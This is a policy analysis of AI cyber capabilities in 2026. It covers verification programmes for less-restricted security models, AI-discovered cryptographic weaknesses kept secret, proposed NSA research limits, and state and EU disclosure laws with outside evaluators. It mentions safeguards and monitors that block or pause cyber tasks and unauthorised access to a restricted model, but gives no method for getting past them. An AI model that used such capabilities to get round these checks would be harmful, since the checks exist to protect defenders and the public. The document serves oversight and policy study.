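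All participants must let Anthropic retain their data. Defense Access users must also switch to phishing-resistant login methods by 15 December 2026 and stop using API keys, the reusable codes that programs use to log in to the service. These rules reflect a sensible threat model, since a criminal who steals an approved account doesn't need to pass any identity check.

On 30 April, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). In August it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and expanded Daybreak, its programme of models and tools for defenders, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Wider access to Astra's security abilities was to come through Daybreak Blue, a part of that programme.

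| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra with default safeguards |
| Route to fewer blocks | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak Blue |
| Who qualifies | Individuals for defensive work, organisations only for penetration testing | Testers first, then vetted defenders; the Astra launch posts contain no criteria |
| What a blocked user can do | Apply to the programme | Sometimes review a paused action and continue |

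OpenAI's launch posts also leave out what it checks about applicants and how a rejected applicant can appeal. When the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex may be able to review the action, but a task run through the API just stops. Anthropic gives blocked users a clearer route by telling those with a legitimate defensive purpose to apply for verification. The researcher whose experience AppSec Santa describes was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. One case is weak evidence of the usual wait, and a check that takes a few hours may be fairly shallow.

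### The case for and against identity checks

Penetration-testing tools once took skill to run and interpret, which limited who could use them. Happe, Cito and Wachter argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) that AI agents have lowered that barrier while also making a tool's actions less predictable and its effects harder to bound. If only one of these had changed, controls on the others could compensate. Vetting can again limit who uses the tools, without making the model less useful to those who pass.

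*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, an essay from a security practitioner, compares the checks to the rules under which banks verify customers, learn their normal activity and look more closely at risky ones. The comparison explains why the checks deter people, since a customer with a verified name has something to lose. It works less well once something has gone wrong, because a bank can freeze an account while the money is still in it, but an exploit still works after the developer closes its writer's account.

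An identity check also can't establish what someone intends to do. A penetration tester who passes the check can still misuse the model, and the unauthorised group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April included a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors. Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a developer's approval does not make a company ready to use such a model safely. The company still has to decide which employees and programs can use it, and for what.

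The checks also keep out some honest researchers. Until October, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain vetted organisations in the United States, and independent penetration testers still can't apply for Red Team Access. Happe and colleagues describe a precedent from 2013, when an international export-control agreement added intrusion software to its list. The controls hindered ordinary work such as sharing flaws across borders and running international bug bounty programmes. After researchers and companies objected, the United States declined to implement the text as written, and negotiators narrowed it. AI developers can change their admission rules much faster than governments can amend an international agreement, but excluded researchers have no comparable forum for objecting.

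There is still a good case for some identity check, because the alternatives are to block this work for everyone or allow it for everyone. A developer could make its checks much easier to judge by publishing how many applicants it rejects, how long decisions take and how many approved accounts it later closes for misuse.

### What defenders gain and lose

Safeguards hinder security staff the most. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most of its customers do not work in security. Someone who analyses malware all day could run into them constantly, and Anthropic acknowledges that its public models' safeguards "block most cyber work". *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published on the blog of Cisco's threat-research group, argues that such restrictions hamper incident response while attackers work without them. Hugging Face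 ran into this problem in July. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the model's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

A vetted team avoids much of this if it applied before the emergency. An organisation that first discovers the blocks during a break-in may lose hours it can't spare, even if the developer approves applications the same day.

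Capable models can help defenders a lot at low cost. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British government trial in which staff used frontier models to examine services at nine government organisations. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, excluding staff time. They already knew about some of these, and they fixed all the critical ones. The trial is good evidence for giving defenders capable models but weaker evidence for a public release, because government departments could pass almost any vetting, and a public version that blocks most security work would have been much less useful to them.

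A public release does add scrutiny of the safeguards. Anyone with an account can try to break them and report what happens, as Amazon did within days of Fable 5's launch. This helps only if the developer can fix the gaps people find before attackers make serious use of them, and with a Critical model the developer has little room for error.

Access alone also leaves much of the defensive work undone. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Project Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. It began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Maintainers don't need an identity check for these scans because they receive the findings without operating the unrestricted model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised $35 million in credits for open-source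 security, including for organisations that work on patches. Those credits pay for model use, so they help with repairs only as far as a model can do the work.

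## The undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say which algorithms were weak or how the researchers had found the weaknesses. Anthropic was already keeping thousands of software flaws secret, but each of those had a maintainer who could write a patch. A patch can't fix a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics, so people have to replace the algorithm wherever they use it, which can take years.

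### The lattice papers that Anthropic published

A few days earlier, Anthropic had published other cryptographic research, and people soon confused the two. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers but could be solved by a large quantum computer. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems, meant to resist both kinds of computer. The main post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards body, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

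On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. It had shared the results two weeks before with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, who published their own assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack would take vastly more computation against NIST's standards than attacks already known, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of its cost against the smallest versions. (The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms.)

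The result matters for the longer term because, if designers scaled up the standards in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expected others to improve the attack, but did not know whether the improvements would ever reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography and to combine schemes based on different mathematics where they could.

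Anthropic had also published attacks in July. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview recovered working keys for a small version of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The model also improved the best attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so publishing them was an easy decision, and it let outsiders check the work. By contrast, the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld are in cryptography that people use every day.

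### Four days of announcements

The public first heard of the weaknesses on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a joint statement. The agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. After consulting the companies, they judged that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

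The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These operators already faced a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, was surprised by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare" in an interview (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

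On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and promised a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement of confidence appears to refer to the published lattice papers, so it may not have covered the secret findings.

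In their joint statement two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

| Question | Public by 5 December | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| What is weak? | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The algorithms |
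| What kind of weakness is it? | A mathematical one that has always existed | The methods for finding and using it |
| Who found it, and when? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, "in recent months" | Exact dates, and whether both companies found the same weaknesses |
| How serious is it? | No immediate threat to the public | What an attack would cost and what equipment it would need |
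| Does it affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No | The evidence for that answer |
| What should people do? | Move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with high-risk systems | Which of their systems use the weak algorithms |

"No immediate threat" is the least informative of these answers because it could mean that an attack is still impractical for anyone to carry out, or that it is practical but known only to people who will not use it. Defenders have until somebody makes the attack practical in the first case, and until somebody hostile discovers it in the second, which could happen without warning. A company deciding how much disruption to accept for a faster migration would want to know which case applies.

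### Confusion, guesses and falling prices

The notices of 2 December were hard to reconcile. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies widely use. But Matishak and Martin (2026) observed in *Feds* that the NSA did not say anyone had broken or weakened these methods, and that none of them was approved for the government's most sensitive networks. It was also unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's lattice papers. If they were, they seemed to be urging everyone to adopt the kind of cryptography that had just come under attack. The guidance offered a clue by leaving the lattice-based standards unchanged, but a clear answer came only three days later.

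That delay is hard to justify. Saying on 2 December that the lattice papers were unrelated would have given attackers almost no new information and removed a good reason for defenders to hesitate.

Several well-known people tried to supply the missing information. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, inferred from the NSA's guidance which algorithms were probably affected. Bruce Schneier passed on what a source had told him about one algorithm. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that two large families of algorithms were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices, and called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Soghoian notes that such remarks may or may not have drawn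 on secret information. Readers had no way to tell, because the people who knew the details had, as Soghoian understands it, agreed to keep them secret.

Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Those experts had no access to the findings, so the fact that they saw no evidence was only weak reassurance.

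Investors reacted too, and Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value and Ethereum 15%, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Cryptocurrencies use digital signatures to prove who owns the coins, so owners had reason to worry, but they couldn't check whether the weaknesses affected those signatures. Hours after the government's warning, the owners of four wallets unused since bitcoin's first year transferred 50 bitcoins from each to newer address formats, according to a CoinDesk report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The report linked the transfers to fears about quantum computers, although the agencies had warned about both quantum computers and the AI companies' discoveries.

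The announcements achieved their main aim with some large companies. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now planned to finish theirs in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, with critical systems done earlier. By comparison, a June executive order had given federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest.

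The new dates are also better evidence of danger than the wording of the notices, because Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are and chose to accept the expense and disruption of moving early. An outsider can reasonably conclude that waiting until 2035 would be unwise, but cannot tell from the dates what to replace first, which is the harder problem.

A hurried change can also do damage by taking important systems offline. Soghoian compares the likely rush to the work organisations did before 2000 to stop computers misreading the date, but without the years of planning and testing. Better information would reduce this risk, since an organisation that knew which systems were safe for now could test their replacements properly.

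### The case for keeping the details secret

Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software flaws because defenders need much longer to act. A browser maker can send a patch to most of its users within days. A new encryption algorithm works only if the devices at both ends of a connection support it, and some equipment can't be updated. The NSA warned that organisations buying equipment without post-quantum protection may later have to replace the hardware. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have money, engineers and full knowledge of the problem, may need until the end of June 2027. That is almost seven months after their statement, more than twice the 90 days that coordinated vulnerability disclosure often allows. If the companies published a practical method on the usual schedule, attackers could use it while most of the internet was still exposed.

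Migration also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can decrypt it later. If an intruder copied patient records that a hospital sent over the internet this year, the hospital could change its encryption next year, but the copy would still use the old kind. These recordings are a reason to keep the method secret for a long time. They are also a reason to tell organisations with long-lived secrets which algorithms to stop using, because every week of delay adds to the recordings they can never protect.

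Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify than withholding the method. Naming an algorithm would help attackers somewhat, since they would know where to look and that the search could succeed. But the government had already revealed that there was something to find, and readers could base guesses on the NSA's list of methods to remove. If the public guesses were right, withholding the names had lost much of its value by 3 December, and if they were wrong, they could have sent defenders to the wrong systems first. The people keeping the secret have to count both possibilities as drawbacks of partial disclosure.

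Others may find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, although they did not say whether they overlapped. In July, a second team using GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route from Mythos Preview's. These cases do not show how soon a hostile group would succeed, but two American companies made such discoveries at about the same time, and they are unlikely to remain the only ones for long. The companies acknowledged this, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs".

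### Defenders who cannot set priorities

Without the names, organisations have trouble deciding where to begin. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems to convert, 200 of which use a weak algorithm, and can convert 100 a month. If the bank knew which 200 were weak, it could convert them all in two months. If it worked in random order, it would have converted about 40 of them by then, and would probably need almost ten months to reach the last one.

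The real harm is smaller than in this example because no sensible bank would convert its systems in random order. NIST advised starting with high-risk and critical systems, and a bank that converts its payment network first will prevent much of the possible harm without knowing the undisclosed weaknesses. Most of the older algorithms also need replacing eventually because of quantum computers, so little of the work would be wasted. The NSA's guidance helped a little more by suggesting that larger versions of established algorithms could serve as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move.

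But that advice doesn't settle close decisions, such as which of two equally important systems a hospital should protect first when each uses a different algorithm. Large companies may get private help, as Cloudflare's briefing suggests, while a small hospital or a volunteer software project has to work from public notices. The people keeping the secret could reduce this unfairness by publishing an order of priority without explaining it. The list would also give attackers a hint, so publishing it would only make sense if the extra protection outweighed that risk. Neither the companies nor the government published any reasoning on whether it would.

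The companies also left out information that would not have helped attackers. They gave no date or condition for publishing the details. They also published no hash of the findings, although Anthropic routinely publishes hashes for software flaws.

### Who gets to tell the public

Soghoian objects mainly to who was making these decisions. NIST sets the civilian standards and would normally explain a problem with them, but it published only one short statement and did not link to it from its home page or news pages. The NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, gave the most useful technical information. The agency protects American communications and also breaks other people's, so it can gain from an unrepaired weakness. Soghoian complained to Reuters, in a remark Wheatley quotes, that outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency.

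The NSA urged people to replace the weak cryptography, as an agency concerned with defence would. This is only weak evidence of good faith, because a secret that two companies already know is worth less to a spy agency. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses beforehand and kept them for its own use. If it had, an earlier warning could have spared organisations a rushed migration. Only people with access to classified information can answer that question, and Soghoian offers no evidence that the agency did know.

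The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell vendors about flaws it knows of. Officials from several agencies weigh a flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the danger of leaving everyone exposed. The process drew wide attention in 2014 after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this.

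Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The White House's 2017 charter focuses on weaknesses in information systems and their components. A mathematical result about an algorithm is not clearly either of these, and there is no single vendor to notify. Such attacks might still be covered, because the charter also mentions NSA-approved cryptographic functions. But it makes the NSA responsible for submitting flaws in those functions, so the agency with the greatest conflict of interest would still be in charge of the first step.

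Even a process that clearly covered mathematics would decide only what the government does. Anthropic and OpenAI made these discoveries and could in principle have published them, unless a law or an agreement with the government stopped them. Soghoian's proposal to include people from outside the intelligence agencies in such decisions would therefore have to cover the companies' decisions too. This would not require publishing the findings. A few cryptographers and people who run hospitals or payment systems could examine them in private, much as CIRG examined the lattice papers, and publish their view of whether the secrecy was reasonable.

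### The NSA's proposed limits on research

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader controls. According to two unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, which carries the report, the agency had sent AI companies a proposal. Its main parts would require people in the AI industry to have a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, give the NSA a first look at any significant findings, and have companies limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

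The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been holding back such research since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November. The joint statement of 5 December did not mention a pause, but it said both companies were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The proposed limit on customers was therefore partly in place before any rule required it.

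Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". There is also a reasonable argument for temporarily pausing this research. Each new attack is another secret that an employee could leak or an intruder could steal, and defenders are not yet ready for the attacks the companies have already found.

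Geller (2026), in the Reuters report *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, writes that large companies and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, had made a related point two days earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

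Goldwasser's argument is against pausing research, and it has less force against withholding a result that researchers have already found. The companies could consistently agree with it while keeping their methods secret. Their use of the argument is harder to reconcile with the reported pauses, and one of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated by their pause.

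How risky a pause is depends on how far behind foreign laboratories are. Wheatley reports that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. By 6 December, Anthropic's pause had lasted between 36 and 66 days, depending on when in October it began. If each day of the pause shortened the lead by a day, Anthropic would have lost 40% to 73% of that margin. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the company's general models kept improving and the gap was four to seven months in the British tests of hacking ability. Even so, a year-long pause would probably give foreign researchers time to catch up in this field.

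Regardless of what foreign rivals do, a broad pause would also reduce testing of the new post-quantum standards just as the world began to depend on them. Governments are telling everyone to adopt these standards as fast as possible, and cryptographers can trust them only if skilled people keep trying and failing to break them. Anthropic's lattice papers came from this kind of work. CIRG had asked for more of it, and wanted AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard they had tried to break each one. A narrower rule could restrict new attacks on the older algorithms while allowing researchers to continue testing the replacements.

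The clearance requirement would be especially disruptive. The companies employ researchers from many countries, and cybersecurity experts told Reuters that foreign staff could lose the right to continue work they had started. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive work on its behalf, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters described the proposal as potentially the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs.

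Sharing findings privately before publication has an older precedent. In the late 1970s, academic research on cryptography was growing quickly, and the NSA worried that published papers would harm its work. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary scheme in which researchers would send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask researchers to change or withhold a paper, but could not compel them to do so. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented and argued against any such restraint.

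Some researchers and companies took part, but the scheme could not stop a determined author or reader from publishing. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. A reviewer then gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The NSA would have some advantages it lacked in the 1980s, when anybody with a good idea could do this research on paper. The most capable models now belong to a few companies that already cooperate with the government, so a first look would be fairly easy to arrange and could give defenders an earlier warning. But the agency could not require one from laboratories in Beijing, or from researchers anywhere who run open-weight models on their own machines. As those models improve, the rule would cover less and less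 of the research, while the companies that obeyed it would still face the same restrictions.

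## What the law makes developers publish, and who may check it

Anthropic published a system card for a model it was not selling to the public, and OpenAI published results that weakened its own case for releasing Astra. Most of what outsiders know about these models comes from voluntary disclosures like these. A few laws now require a minimum level of disclosure. California's has applied since January 2026, the European Union began enforcing its rules in August, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish some information about dangerous models, but developers give much of the detail to a regulator instead.

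### California's SB 53

The Californian law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using models in-house. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

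The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries, so a developer could comply without giving any test scores. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good argument against fixing safety measures in statute, but it doesn't justify letting developers leave out their test conditions.

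Developers send other information only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office will give legislators and the governor an annual anonymized report on incidents.

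Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know that something has been withheld, whereas before December many organisations did not know this about the cryptographic weaknesses.

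The law's definition of catastrophic risk fits offensive-security models poorly. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, the definition would not cover a criminal who gets a browser exploit from a model and personally carries out the attack, although it does cover expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because the model could write exploits, so the law could miss much of the danger that led to that decision.

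The law also contains a marginal-risk test. It excludes information that is already available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's model. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June, that other public models could find the same flaws, would not have put a risk outside the law. The test prevents developers from using one another's releases to excuse their own, but it can also overstate the risk a model adds when attackers already have a substitute.

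SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers exaggeration as well as reassurance, so critics who suspect that a warning is a publicity stunt can cite the law. It would be hard to enforce against a vague warning, because the state would have to show what was false about it.

### New York and Illinois

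New York copied most of this language. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same rules on redaction and nearly the same list of things to publish, though the framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail". Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. These reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law.

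The more important difference may be the regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including additional publication requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could therefore require developers to publish test conditions or a fuller threat model without a new law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the attorney general had set up a team to enforce the act.

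Illinois passed a similar law in July and was the first state to require an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer hires the auditor and must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. A developer with a weak framework could pass such an audit by following that framework.

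### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which its preamble links to offensive cyber capabilities, among other things. They must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so the regulator can learn of it before anyone outside the company uses it. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply, and the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it.

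The code's safety chapter comes closer than either state law to requiring a threat model. A signatory identifies systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks that a model makes easier. It then does risk modelling, working out the steps by which the model could lead to harm. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and compares the result with limits set in advance. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as something that continues throughout the model's life, not only before launch.

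The signatory puts the results in a model report, which must justify the decision that the risk is acceptable, and sends the full report to the Commission's AI Office. It has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Europe therefore requires a much better account than California does, but does not guarantee that the public will see much of it.

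The AI Office can check these accounts. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own tests and order corrections (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). As a last resort, it can restrict a model's availability. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's unit for evaluating models has only 36 people.

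In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation determines whether a model is safe, and when to stop testing. The office can read the results without learning that these were choices, and more staff would not solve that problem. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such decisions. Developers would have to disclose them but could still make them as they liked. The list would have been useful for OpenAI's Astra, where the most important choice was what counted as a "hardened" target.

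| | California | New York | European Union, under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| For the public | Framework; transparency report with risk summaries | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| For the regulator only | Internal-use summaries; incident reports in 15 days | Internal-use summaries; incident reports in 72 hours | Full framework and model report; incident reports in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
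| Model for selected partners | Public report required, unless partners mainly develop or evaluate the model | The same | Depends on whether the model is on the EU market |
| Model used only in-house | No public report on the model | No public report on the model | Notification to the Commission; other duties uncertain |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

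### What the rules would have required for Mythos Preview

California's law was already in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The law counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Although the public had no access, the programme was therefore very probably a deployment, for which Anthropic had to publish a transparency report by 7 April.

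A system card can serve as the transparency report, and Anthropic's contained far more than the minimum. The law required basic facts about the model, its uses and its restrictions, along with the summaries of catastrophic risk. It did not require the Firefox results, the number of flaws, the rate of false alarms or the hashes. It also did not require Anthropic to explain how outsiders might get hold of the model or what would end the restriction.

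SB 53 left Anthropic to decide whether to withhold Mythos Preview. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* points out that the law does not forbid releasing a model with catastrophic risks. It only requires the developer to review its assessments and safeguards before deciding. A developer must also follow its own framework, but Anthropic had said that its scaling policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

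California required no public report during the weeks when only Anthropic's staff were using the model. At most, the Office of Emergency Services would have received a confidential summary of any risk assessment. If Anthropic had never given the model to partners, this could have continued indefinitely. The law therefore requires the least public information about the models that a developer withholds most completely. This gap covers the period METR had warned about in 2025, though developers have much larger commercial and security motives for withholding models than avoiding disclosure.

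New York's law would have led to almost the same public report if it had been in force. The state could close part of the gap by writing further rules, but so far the statute itself leaves internal use to the regulator.

Anthropic's disclosure duties under the EU AI Act depend on whether Mythos Preview was on the EU market. CMS thought it unclear whether the Act would apply to a model that was unavailable in the EU but was used to attack systems there. It also thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the Act did apply, Anthropic would have had to give the AI Office a full model report, including risk modelling for cyberattacks, and might have had to publish a summary. If it did not, the office might have had little beyond the notification. The Commission could not yet impose fines in April.

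None of the three sets of rules would therefore have resolved the complaints about Anthropic's evidence. These laws matter more for a developer that would otherwise publish nothing. For example, Meta released open-weight models in 2025 without an assessment against its own framework, and California would now require a summary of one if such models passed the computing threshold. But a company with less than $500 million in revenue must publish only basic facts about its model, with no risk assessment. This exception spares small firms some paperwork, but the danger from open weights doesn't depend on the developer's revenue the year before.

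### Voluntary federal commitments and three bills

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed one set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

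The companies will therefore have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December may have to agree the scope of the audit with the company and then revise it in February. Neither date is a deadline for publishing anything, so the accord could improve what the companies do internally without helping outsiders judge it.

Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, but none had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

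- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** would also let the government block a dangerous model, but it would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to follow.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

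Requiring approval before release would have given officials a formal way to raise questions about Fable 5 before the public had it, instead of ordering restrictions three days later. But the department that would hold this power did not explain its reasons in the June letter. A licence decision would be no easier to check than that order unless the regulator had to publish its criteria and evidence. A rule that takes effect at release could also miss models that a company uses only in-house.

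The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could examine those models, so of the three it would best fill the gap in the state laws. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened on 1 January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. New York may move sooner. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed firms, more power to scrutinise models during development and possible limits on computing resources. Licensing would give the state some control over who can audit, a choice that Illinois largely leaves to the developer.

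### Who does the checking

Government institutes have produced the most useful outside evidence so far. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks of its own choosing and published results within six days of the announcement. Taxpayers fund it, but it relies on developers for early access because it has no legal power to demand an unreleased model. America's CAISI has a similar role but reports less consistently. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before the government lifted the export order, and the public learned its conclusions mainly from Anthropic.

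In October 2026 Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which six METR staff would have access like that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. When a test result raises a question, they should be able to consult the people and records behind it, including for unreleased models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

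The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and they can call on a regulator with legal powers. METR's staff work inside Anthropic by agreement, so they have a reason to avoid a dispute that could end the work. The ban on vetoes helps because Anthropic would have to end the arrangement openly to prevent future criticism. How well this works will depend on what counts as a "narrow" redaction and whether METR tells readers when it disagrees with a redaction.

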